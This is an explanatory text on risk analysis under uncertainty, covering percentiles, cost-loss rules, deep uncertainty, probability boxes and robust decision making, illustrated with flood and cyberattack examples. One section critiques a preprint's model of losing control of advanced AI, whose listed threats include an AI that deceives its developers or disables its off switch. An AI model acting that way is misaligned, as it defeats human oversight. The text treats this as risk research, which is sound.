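Suppose the analyst fits a lognormal distribution to the expert's 90 per cent range of €1 million to €100 million for the damage from a cyberattack.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P50 (median) | Half of the runs lie below it | €10 million |
| Mean | Average of all runs | €27 million |
| P80 | 80 per cent of runs lie below it | €32 million |
| P90 | 90 per cent of runs lie below it | €60 million |
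| 95 per cent value at risk | The 95th percentile of the loss | €100 million |
| 95 per cent expected shortfall | Average of the worst 5 per cent of runs | €215 million |
| Exceedance probability for €150 million | Share of runs above that amount | 2.7 per cent |

The exceedance probability suits a manager who has a fixed limit, such as the loss at which an insurer fails. Regulators can set the acceptable probability in advance. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation authority, which requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

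A percentile is useful to a manager who has to choose an amount. Suppose a city is building a reserve for cyberattack damage. Each euro it sets aside and does not need costs 5 cents in lost income, and each euro it lacks costs 20 cents in emergency borrowing. The city should keep adding money until the next euro has a 20 per cent chance of being needed, because the expected costs of lacking that euro and of holding it unnecessarily are then equal (0.2 × 20 cents = 0.8 × 5 cents). That point is P80, or €32 million. If emergency borrowing cost 45 cents per euro, the right level would be P90. Many organisations choose P80 or P90 by habit, but each choice implies a view about how much worse a shortage is than a surplus.

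Value at risk does not measure how large the losses beyond it are, which is a well-known weakness. Lognormal, log-uniform and uniform distributions all fit the expert's range, and the 95 per cent value at risk is €100 million for each. The expected shortfall is €215 million for the lognormal, €114 million for the log-uniform and €103 million for the uniform. It is easy to calculate, since with 10,000 runs the analyst averages the 500 highest losses. But it is no more certain than the tail of the distribution, which the analyst chose in this case.

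### When a precaution pays

For a yes-or-no decision, the usual rule compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution pays if this is more than C, which means

p > C / L

Suppose engineers find that the example district will suffer €100 million of flood damage if its true risk score is above 70, and none otherwise. Pumps that would prevent the damage cost €3 million, so they are worth buying, on average, if the probability of a score above 70 is more than 3 per cent. If the errors in hazard, exposure and vulnerability are independent, that probability is 1.3 per cent, and officials should reject the pumps. If the correlations between the errors are 0.5, it rises to 5.2 per cent, and officials should buy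 the pumps.

The average score is 56 in both cases. Whether the district gets its pumps therefore depends on an assumption that many simulation programs make by default. The probability reaches 3 per cent at a correlation of about 0.23, so the analysts only have to judge whether the true correlation is above or below that.

If they consider correlations of 0 and 0.5 equally likely, the average probability is 3.25 per cent and the pumps are just worth buying. The rule uses only this average, however uncertain the probability is. The uncertainty does matter in deciding whether to find out more first. A study that revealed the correlation would let the officials skip the pumps in the 1.3 per cent case, which would cut their average cost from €3 million to €2.15 million, so the study is worth up to €0.85 million. If the analysts could not give even rough odds for the correlation, they would need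 a method for finding choices that do acceptably well under many assumptions, such as robust decision making.

The rule also depends on the precaution being fully effective. If the pumps prevented only half of the damage, the threshold would double to 6 per cent and the officials should reject them even at 5.2 per cent. Under the rule, a 1 per cent chance of losing €100 million also counts as no worse than a certain loss of €1 million. A district that the flood would bankrupt has good reason to pay more than the expected loss, as households do when they buy insurance.

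### Scores without a unit of harm

The pump calculation worked only because the engineers had linked a score of 70 to €100 million of damage. Most composite indices have no such link. Their scores are ordinal, meaning a higher score indicates more risk but not how much more, so a district at 70 does not necessarily face twice the harm of one at 35.

Suppose one district is certain to score 60 and another is equally likely to score 40 or 80, so both average 60. If scores of 40, 60 and 80 correspond to damage of €1 million, €5 million and €50 million, the expected damage is €5 million in the first district and €25.5 million in the second. If a score of 60 corresponds to €40 million instead, the first district has the higher expected damage. In both cases, a higher score means more damage, so the index alone doesn't show which district needs funding more.

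The chance of scoring above 70 does not depend on how scores translate into damage, and a percentile of the score translates into the same percentile of the damage. Officials can therefore use an ordinal index to estimate how likely a district is to cross a threshold they have set. But its mean and expected shortfall do depend on that translation, so officials cannot use them to decide whether a precaution is worth its price.

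Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a composite score of this kind for weaknesses in AI systems. They sorted more than 1,200 recorded incidents into 29 groups of technical weakness. The score for each starts with likelihood multiplied by impact, which an exponential function transforms to express aversion to risk. Further layers adjust it for:

- the context and the rules that apply, such as the European Union's AI Act
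- technical exposure, for example to deliberate attacks or to gradual changes in the data
- where the system operates and how much risk remains after safeguards

The last layer uses Bayesian methods and Monte Carlo simulation to show how much the score could vary, so a user can compare its P50 with its P90.

A P90 far above the P50 is a useful sign that a weakness could be much more serious than its typical score suggests, but it cannot be used in the cost-loss rule. Multiplying ratings also hides large differences in harm. On scales from 1 to 5, a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2 give the same product as a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5. The first might mean an even chance of losing €10,000, an expected loss of €5,000, while the second might mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 billion, an expected loss of €1 million. Incident records alone cannot supply the probabilities the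 rule needs, because they do not show how many systems ran without trouble.

Records of past disasters can help link an index's values to actual harm. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a warning system whose risk index is a weighted sum of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and social behaviour. The system estimates the weights partly from historical disasters and adjusts its risk levels to match how often harmful outcomes followed. It then compares simulated values of the index with thresholds for actions such as evacuation messages, and treats a missed disaster as worse than a false alarm.

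That penalty works like the cost-loss rule. If officials regard a missed disaster as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, they should send the warning once the probability passes 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. They still have to choose this ratio, but unlike a threshold of 70 on an unexplained scale, it concerns consequences they can discuss.

### Multiplying very uncertain factors

Risk models that estimate harm in euros usually multiply several factors. When these factors are very uncertain, the mean of the product can be far above its median.

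Suppose analysts estimate a yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, successful attacks per attacker, records stolen per attack and cost per record. They know each factor only to within ten times in either direction, so its 90 per cent range runs from a tenth of its median to ten times its median. If the factors are lognormal and independent, the 90 per cent range of the product runs from a hundredth of its median to 100 times its median. For a lognormal quantity,

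mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm. Here σ is 1.4 for each factor and 2.8 for the product, which makes the mean about 50 times the median.

About 92 per cent of runs fall below this mean, and the highest 1 per cent account for two-thirds of it. Multiplying four medians gives a fair picture of a typical outcome, but the cost-loss rule requires the mean, and using the product of medians instead would lead it to reject many worthwhile precautions. The mean is also hard to estimate by simulation. With 10,000 runs, its standard error is half the mean, so it is better to calculate the mean by formula or use far more runs.

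The opposite mistake is to look only at the mean. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines estimates of the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Scientists have long made these estimates by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Many of the estimates are high, which makes it puzzling that nobody has detected another civilisation.

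Sandberg, Drexler and Ord begin with an invented example in which nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, are multiplied to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a star. If every factor is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it is empty would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from this range, the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of cases.

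The simulation still gives an average of 100 civilisations, but the median is only about 9, because some runs produce thousands and many produce very few. Using only the single estimate of 100 therefore greatly understates the chance of an empty galaxy. With distributions based on current science, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on how much they infer from the failure to detect anyone. For the observable universe, the range is 39 to 85 per cent. These results depend on very wide distributions for how easily life begins, which nobody can check against other planets.

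### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Researchers have begun to apply the same method to harm from AI. The most detailed work comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies how to manage AI risks. Murray and colleagues set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
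3. Estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, from historical data and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its results on a set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit distributions to the answers and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation.

Each run uses one randomly chosen expert's answers for all the factors. This preserves some of the dependence between the factors, because if that expert is pessimistic about everything, all the inputs to the run are pessimistic.

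Breaking a scenario into smaller parts makes each estimate easier and shows which part contributes most to the risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it can make the total less accurate, because the model may miss routes that an expert would include in a single overall judgement. Experts may also picture different events when they answer narrow questions, so that the combined figures don't describe a coherent scenario. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers would notice gross errors, but the test was very small.

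*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. Each gave 50 estimates per round for just one scenario, ransomware against small companies, so a language model simulating five different experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

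In seven of the nine scenarios, expected yearly damage was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. It rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve every test task. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase from existing AI. The increases came from more attacks in some scenarios and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others, so none of the four factors consistently drove them.

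Expected damage fell in the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason is that the language model predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other is a statistical artefact of the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the no-AI baseline. For example, if the baseline damage has a median of €10 million and a 90 per cent range of €1 million to €100 million, its mean is €27 million. Keeping the median but narrowing the range to between €5 million and €20 million lowers the mean to €11 million, even though the estimated damage from a typical attack has not changed. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces these risks.

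In the ransomware scenario, the probabilities from experts simulated by a language model were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but the simulated figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. If three quantities in a product are each 70 per cent too low, the result is 97 per cent too low. The increases in total risk based on the human estimates were sometimes more than ten times as large as those based on the model's. The distribution of the human results was also so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the results, as happens with products of uncertain factors.

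The resulting ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. If analysts knew for certain that a €100 million attack occurs once a century on average, the expected damage would be exactly €1 million a year, with no range around it, but an insurer would still face a loss of €100 million in some years. The 95th percentile of SaferAI's distribution is therefore not a value at risk for next year. Murray and colleagues also expect damage per attack to have a long upper tail that their experts' ranges may not capture, and suggest modelling it separately.

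They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, but recommend using the numbers for relative questions, such as which defences to strengthen first. That is sensible within a scenario, but comparisons between scenarios are less safe because the language model's narrow ranges lowered some results more than others. The models also leave out improvements in defence. Before releasing an AI system, a company would need to compare the total risk from cyberattacks with a limit, and the nine scenarios do not add up to that total.

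### A 12.8 per cent chance of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates a 12.8 per cent probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 per cent range of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent. Its analysts describe the narrow range as a sign of consistency and robustness, but it comes mostly from the way they set up the simulation, as the published inputs show.

The model has six threats, such as an AI system that deceives its developers or one that disables its off switch. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it, and every barrier has a probability of failing. For rapid self-improvement, the central values are

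0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.016

The 0.15 is the probability of the threat, and the other figures are the failure probabilities of containment, limits on computing power, and alignment techniques (methods for making an AI system pursue the intended goals). The model adds the results for the six threats. Each of the 23 inputs has a triangular distribution, and the computer drew their values independently in each of 1,000 runs.

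Recalculating from these inputs gives a mean of 12.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range of about 11.1 to 14.8, slightly wider than the published range. The standard deviation is 20 to 24 per cent of the mean for each threat but only 9 per cent for the total, because the draws are independent and high results for some threats usually offset low results for others.

The assumption that the inputs are independent is hard to defend here. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power each appear as a barrier against three of the threats. If alignment turns out to be harder than expected, alignment techniques will probably fail more often against all three, but the simulation draws a separate failure probability for each threat. In the extreme case where all 23 inputs are high or low together, the same distributions give a 90 per cent range of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent, more than four times as wide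 as the range with independent inputs. The correct width is presumably somewhere between the two.

In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, moving the starting probabilities of all six threats to their lower limits gives 8.2 per cent, and moving them to their upper limits gives 17.9 per cent. Both figures are far outside the published range because independent draws almost never put all six inputs at the same extreme.

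The input ranges are also narrow. Each barrier's failure probability varies by at most 10 percentage points from its central value, so the total must fall between 4.3 and 30.1 per cent. Yet the preprint cites a survey in which estimates for a similar risk ran from 10 to 80 per cent. According to the preprint's notes, no source states the range for many of the barriers, and the analysts inferred it from general remarks.

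The range does not account for doubts about the model itself. The list of threats may be incomplete, and some of the barriers may never exist. For example, the model assumes that international governance of AI will be in place and stop a threat a little less than half of the time. Without such governance, the mean rises to 16.6 per cent, above the top of the published range.

The preprint misinterprets its second result, an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, as the severity once control is lost, and concludes that safeguards would usually limit the harm. The formula multiplies each consequence by the probability of losing control, which makes the score low even if the consequences are terrible. Without that factor, the central inputs give a score of about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences that could occur together. The severity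 ratings are also ordinal, so their sum has no clear meaning.

How much the narrow range matters depends on the decision. It matters little when the analysts compare their result with the one-in-a-million level that US and Canadian agencies use for polluted sites, because 6 per cent would exceed that level as clearly as 14 per cent does. It matters more in deciding whether to pay for a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The published range lies entirely above 10 per cent, which suggests that further study could not change that decision. With fully dependent inputs, however, more than a quarter of the runs fall below 10 per cent, so it may be worth learning more before paying.

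## When no single probability distribution can be defended

The loss-of-control model uses a single distribution for each input, although experts disagree widely about the risk. When experts disagree this much, an analyst can still pick a distribution and run the simulation, but has no good reason to prefer that distribution to a different one picked by a colleague.

### Deep uncertainty

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

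- the model that connects the main causes to the results
- the probability distributions for the uncertain quantities in the model
- how good or bad each outcome would be

The economist Frank Knight drew a narrower distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He spoke of "risk" when people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, as insurers often do, and of "uncertainty" when a situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. Deep uncertainty also covers disagreement. If two engineers each have a confident, well-argued distribution for the same river, but the distributions conflict, a town council that relies on both faces deep uncertainty, even though neither engineer feels uncertain in Knight's sense.

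A wide range does not by itself make uncertainty deep. Hail damage in a large country may vary tenfold from year to year, but insurers with a century of claims data can agree on how often each amount of damage occurs. On the five-level scale in *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, this would be level 2, where statistics describe the uncertainty adequately. At level 4, people can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood, and at level 5 they know only that they do not know what could happen.

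### A district whose average hazard is in dispute

Suppose the example district's scores for hazard, exposure and vulnerability vary independently from year to year, with the same standard deviations as before. One flood model gives a long-run average hazard score of 50 and another gives 70. The engineers cannot tell which model is better, or how likely the values in between are.

| Average hazard | Average index | Chance of exceeding 70 in a year | How often |
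|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 0.1 per cent | Once in about 770 years |
| 60 | 56 | 1.3 per cent | Once in 76 years |
| 70 | 61 | 7.7 per cent | Once in 13 years |

The engineers therefore know only that the chance lies between 0.1 and 7.7 per cent. An analyst who gives the average hazard a uniform distribution from 50 to 70 gets an average chance of about 2.2 per cent. This figure is correct, but an official who sees only it cannot tell that the highest plausible chance is about 60 times the lowest.

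The choice of distribution can also reverse a decision. Suppose the district can rent pumps for €3 million a year, and they would prevent €100 million of damage in any year when the index exceeds 70. By the cost-loss rule, the pumps are worth renting if the chance of exceeding 70 is above 3 per cent, which it is not under the uniform distribution. Another analyst might give each flood model an even chance of being right. The average chance across the models is then 3.9 per cent, and the district should rent the pumps. Both distributions are centred on 60, and the engineers have no evidence that favours one over the other.

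### The case against a single simulation

Critics of Monte Carlo simulation under deep uncertainty argue as follows:

1. A simulation needs one distribution for every uncertain input.
2. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not single out one distribution.
3. The analyst therefore has to choose one for some other reason, such as convention or convenience.
4. The simulated percentages depend on that choice, so they are more precise than the analyst's knowledge.

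According to *Distribution-free uncertainty propagation* (Ferson and Gray, 2021), the requirements of Monte Carlo simulation include specified distributions and assumptions about how the inputs depend on each other. Analysts who defend a uniform distribution usually rely on the principle of indifference, but that principle gives different answers depending on the scale used.

In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) reports asking members of a mailing list for risk analysts to multiply two numbers, knowing only that one was between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic approach, and most of them proposed a Monte Carlo simulation with uniform inputs. This simulation gives the same range but puts most of the results near the middle. It gives only a 2.6 per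 cent chance of a product above 0.18, although the two numbers could be 0.4 and 0.5.

The false precision grows with the number of unknown inputs. Suppose an index is the average of ten indicators, and its builders know only that each lies between 0 and 100. The index could be anything from 0 to 100, but a simulation with independent uniform inputs gives a 90 per cent range of 35 to 65. With 100 such indicators, the range shrinks to between 45 and 55. The builders would seem to know the index to within five points, although they know only the limits of each indicator.

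Ferson accepts that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single fixed number. But in risk analysis for public health and the environment, he thinks a probability should describe how often harm occurs, not what an analyst believes. He acknowledges that most probability theorists no longer limit probability to frequencies.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that officials cannot avoid using a probability. If the district rents the pumps, its officials are acting as if the chance of exceeding 70 is more than 3 per cent, and if it does not, they are acting as if the chance is lower. Declining to name a figure only makes their assumption harder to examine.

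The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey added an argument for keeping such probabilities consistent. Suppose an official would pay €60 for a ticket worth €100 if the district floods next year, and €60 for a ticket worth €100 if it does not. An official who buys both spends €120 and gets back €100, a certain loss of €20. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. People can avoid one by giving the two outcomes probabilities that add up to 1 and betting accordingly.

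On this view, an analyst who is unsure of a distribution should widen it or add another layer, such as a distribution for the average hazard. For a decision about a single year, the layers reduce to one number. If the analyst's beliefs about the average hazard are uniform, it is 2.2 per cent, and the 0.1 and 7.7 do not matter. Knight conceded that in an isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable.

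The Dutch book argument does not require a single probability, however, because people can buy and sell at different prices. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) cites the statistician Peter Walley, who defined the lower probability of an event as the most a person would pay for a bet that returns 1 if it happens. A district official might pay at most €0.13 for a ticket worth €100 if the index exceeds 70, and sell one for no less than €7.70. No combination of trades at those prices would guarantee the official a loss.

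But the gap between 13 cents and €7.70 does not help the official decide about the pumps, and a district that puts off the decision has in effect chosen to go without them. Insurers face the same difficulty. An opinion article, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world* (2026), argues that predict-then-act models are failing and suggests basing premiums on resilience instead. But an insurer still needs some idea of the losses it will have to pay in order to set any premium.

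The Bayesian reply works best for one person making one decision and less well for a group, because members can disagree even when each one's probabilities are consistent. Lempert and colleagues expect opposing parties to choose the probabilities that support the policy they already prefer. A published figure of 2.2 per cent would also look like a finding about the river, even though it comes mostly from one analyst's choice of distribution.

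### Kay and King's position

In *Radical Uncertainty*, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King (2020) want people to do without numerical probabilities in far more cases. They distinguish between resolvable and radical uncertainty. People can resolve the first kind by looking something up or by using a known distribution, such as that of a roulette wheel, but they can't resolve radical uncertainty in either way.

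In an article about the book, Kay criticises Monte Carlo simulations that use invented inputs, arguing that "different guesstimates of the same thing do not constitute a probability distribution." He accepts that such simulations may illustrate the range of possible outcomes or show which inputs matter most. He answers the Dutch book argument by saying that sensible people refuse most bets, partly because whoever offers a bet may know more than they do. He recommends that decision makers first ask "What is going on here?", then describe realistically how they expect events to unfold, and choose a plan that can survive if that expectation proves wrong.

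Kay and King's main example is Covid-19. Their book, published as the pandemic was spreading, had warned that the world must expect an epidemic caused by a new virus. Kay says that it still makes no sense to ask for the probability of an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. This example is not very convincing, because no health ministry needed such a specific probability. To decide how many masks to store, a ministry needs the rough chance of any pandemic in the next decade or two, and past pandemics provide some evidence of that. Kay and King accept, in a passage quoted in ACCA's *Radical uncertainty* (2020), that some problems cannot be solved without probabilities.

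UnHerd's review *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020) agrees with Kay and King that people should not mistake models for reality, but advises readers to keep using models, with wide margins of error and room for unknown events. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) accepts several of Kay and King's criticisms of complex models but objects to narratives that ignore the principles of probability. That objection applies to the pumps, because a realistic story about a flood would remind officials that a flood is possible but would not show whether €3 million a year is too much to pay for protection.

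### Two-level Monte Carlo

Analysts can continue to use simulation if they keep variability and ignorance apart. In the district, each year's hazard score varies by chance, while its long-run average is fixed but unknown. A two-level simulation handles them in separate loops:

1. In the outer loop, the computer draws a value for the unknown quantity, for example an average hazard of 57.
2. In the inner loop, it keeps that value fixed and simulates 10,000 years of scores.
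3. It records the share of those years in which the index exceeds 70, which is about 0.7 per cent in this case.
4. It returns to the first step and repeats the process, say 200 times.
5. The analyst reports how the 200 shares are spread, without averaging them.

If the outer draws come from a uniform distribution, 90 per cent of the shares lie between 0.2 and 6.6 per cent. The officials can now see that the pumps might be a bargain or a waste, depending on the average hazard. The National Academies point out a similar need in nuclear risk analysis, where a curve of possible losses only partly reflects uncertainty about the probabilities behind it.

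The outer percentages still depend on a distribution that nobody can defend. *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (Ferson and Ginzburg, 1996) objects to two-level simulation because it often requires such unjustified assumptions. An analyst could instead report only the lowest and highest shares. With one unknown quantity, 200 draws would come close to the true limits of 0.1 and 7.7 per cent.

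With several unknowns, random draws rarely reach the most extreme combinations. If the long-run averages of all three scores could be up to 10 points above or below their central values, the chance of exceeding 70 could be as high as 26 per cent. The highest share found in 200 outer draws, however, would typically be only about 18 per cent. *Interval Monte Carlo as an Alternative to Second-Order Sampling* reports the same problem in models of declining animal populations, where two-level sampling can underestimate the upper bound on the risk when many parameters are unknown. The district's analysts could avoid this problem by setting all three averages to their upper limits, because a higher average always raises the index. In a more complicated model, they might not know in advance which combination is worst.

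The two loops also multiply the number of runs. The district needs 200 × 10,000, or two million runs, which take seconds when each run is a weighted sum. If each run were an hour-long flood simulation, a single computer would take more than two centuries.

### Probability boxes

Ferson and Ginzburg propose using intervals for ignorance and probabilities for variability. A probability box does this by placing a lower and an upper bound on an unknown distribution. If F(x) is the probability that a quantity is at most x, the box consists of two curves such that

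lower bound at x ≤ F(x) ≤ upper bound at x

for every x. The district's box lies between the curve for an average hazard of 50 and the curve for an average of 70.

| Index level | Lowest chance of exceeding it | Highest chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 60 | 8 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 70 | 0.1 per cent | 7.7 per cent |

This box still assumes that the scores follow normal distributions. *Whereof one cannot speak*, by Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, shows how to build a box without assuming any shape. Suppose the analysts know only that hazard is between 0 and 100 and averages 60. The share of years with scores of 90 or more is largest when those scores are all exactly 90 and the rest are 0. If q is that share, then 90q = 60, so q is 67 per cent. The lowest possible share is zero, since hazard could be 60 every year. The normal distribution used so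 far gives 0.1 per cent, a figure that depends almost entirely on the assumed shape.

Each additional fact narrows the box. A known median is especially useful because every possible distribution must then pass through the same point. Analysts with only a few measurements can build the box from a statistical confidence band around the data.

To add two independent inputs, the computer cuts each input's probability box into, say, 100 slices of equal probability, each of which is an interval. Adding every slice of one input to every slice of the other gives 10,000 intervals. The sorted lower ends of these intervals form one edge of the new box, and the sorted upper ends form the other. A different formula gives bounds that hold for any dependence between the inputs.

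If the model is right and the input boxes contain the true distributions, the final box must contain the true distribution of the result. A simulation with guessed distributions has no such guarantee. In one of Ferson's examples, a number between 0.2 and 0.3 is multiplied by a lognormal quantity with a median of 5. A simulation that assumes a uniform distribution for the first number gives about a 15 per cent chance that the product is below 1. The true chance could be as high as 50 per cent, because if the first number is 0.2, the product is below 1 whenever the second is below its median.

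However, the bounds may be too wide to guide a choice. If the rent were €8 million a year, the officials could decide not to rent the pumps, because even the highest chance in the range of 0.1 to 7.7 per cent would not justify that price. At €3 million, they still do not know whether to rent them.

The calculation can also make bounds too wide when an input appears more than once in a formula. Suppose an index is w × hazard + (1 − w) × exposure, both scores are 50, and w lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The index is always 50, but if the computer treats the two appearances of w as separate unknowns, it gives a range of 30 to 70. The analyst can sometimes avoid this by rewriting the formula so that each input appears only once.

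The limits of the intervals are judgements, and experts' ranges are often too narrow. The true average hazard could therefore be 75, in which case the guarantee would not hold.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making begins with the available plans instead of the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues developed it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for policies whose effects last for decades. The work goes through these steps:

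1. The analysts and the people affected list the possible plans, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the models that connect them.
2. A computer tests every plan in a large number of plausible futures, from hundreds to millions.
3. For each future, it calculates each plan's regret, which is how much worse the plan does than the best plan for that future.
4. The analysts search for the conditions under which a promising plan fails.
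5. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, often by letting it adapt to new information, and test it again.

The aim is to find a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in many futures and by the standards of people with different values, even if it is not the best plan in any one future.

In the district, a search shows that going without pumps is the wrong choice once the average hazard is above about 64. A third plan could therefore be to spend €0.5 million a year on river gauges and rent the pumps only if the gauges measure an average above 64. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each plan in millions of euros, assuming the gauges have already measured the true average.

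| Plan | Average hazard 50 | Average hazard 60 | Average hazard 70 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pumps | 0.1 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Pumps every year | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Gauges first | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The gauges plan never costs over €0.5 million more than the best choice, and the officials can adopt it without agreeing on how likely each average is. But the table makes this plan look better than it is. Hazard varies so much from year to year that ten years of readings would still leave a standard error of about 3 points. The district could also flood before the gauges had provided enough data.

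Lempert and colleagues tried the method on a much larger problem, sustainable development over the twenty-first century. RAND experts played people on different sides of the debate. A computer model generated futures that differed in factors such as how fast the world economy grew and how quickly growth became less harmful to the environment. The team used four measures of success, some focused on human development in rich countries and others covering the whole world and including the environment.

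The team first tested fixed strategies, ranging from staying the course to a crash effort to protect the environment, and found that none was robust. They then tried strategies with near-term milestones. They searched by computer for the future in which one of these, No Increase, did worst, and used the result to look for a better strategy. They settled on one with a "safety valve", which *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes for climate policy as a way to ensure that emissions fall without the cost becoming too high. The team then looked for the future in which this strategy did worst, and tested the strategy against a range of surprising futures.

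The study shows how searching for failures can improve a plan even when people disagree about probabilities and values. It is weaker evidence that the safety valve would work in practice, because every future came from the same simplified model, and running more futures cannot make up for anything important the model leaves out. Lempert and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, which predicted economic collapse from a shortage of resources. Its critics pointed out that a modeller in 1900 could not have foreseen the Green Revolution, the large rise in crop yields in the twentieth century.

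The choice of futures can also determine which plan looks best. If the district had no gauges and its officials wanted to minimize their largest possible regret, they would rent the pumps every year, because that regret is €2.9 million with pumps and €4.7 million without. But if the analysts had stopped at an average hazard of 68 instead of 70, the largest regret without pumps would be €2.6 million, and the officials would not rent them. A two-point difference in the most extreme future reverses the decision, although nobody has said how likely that future is.

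The share of futures in which a plan fails is not a probability either. Going without pumps is the wrong choice in about 29 per cent of futures when their average hazards are spaced evenly between 50 and 70, but a different spacing would give a different share. If no plan does well in every future, officials still have to judge how seriously to take the futures in which their preferred plan fails. This is easier than agreeing on a whole distribution, because for the pumps they only have to judge whether an average hazard above 64 is likely enough to justify installing them.

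## Presenting ranges to decision makers

Officials need to understand what the analysts know about the average hazard before they can judge whether it is likely enough to exceed 64 to justify pumps. Many analysts leave the range out of the summary because they fear that readers will distrust an uncertain figure or misread it. Researchers, studying mostly members of the public, have found that ranges do little harm to trust but that people often misread them.

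### Whether a range costs trust

For *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence admitting that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They gave these average ratings on a seven-point scale:

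| | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

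The format of the range also affected trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce their trust in the figure, but giving the range without the 116,000 or writing it as "±99,000" did. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers did not notice that it meant the figure was uncertain.

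The team then tried a range in a live BBC News article, which gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers trusted the figure equally with and without the range (1,531 took part across all versions of the article). They already thought highly of the statisticians, so an agency with a poor reputation might get a different result.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points out of seven, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, a range had no significant effect on trust, whether the figure was for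 current deaths or a forecast for the following week.

Trust may survive partly because readers ignore the range, which makes this result less reassuring than it looks. In the second study, readers who saw a range rated the current figure no more uncertain than those who did not (3.70 against 3.72). Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of a range did not change how uncertain a figure seemed.

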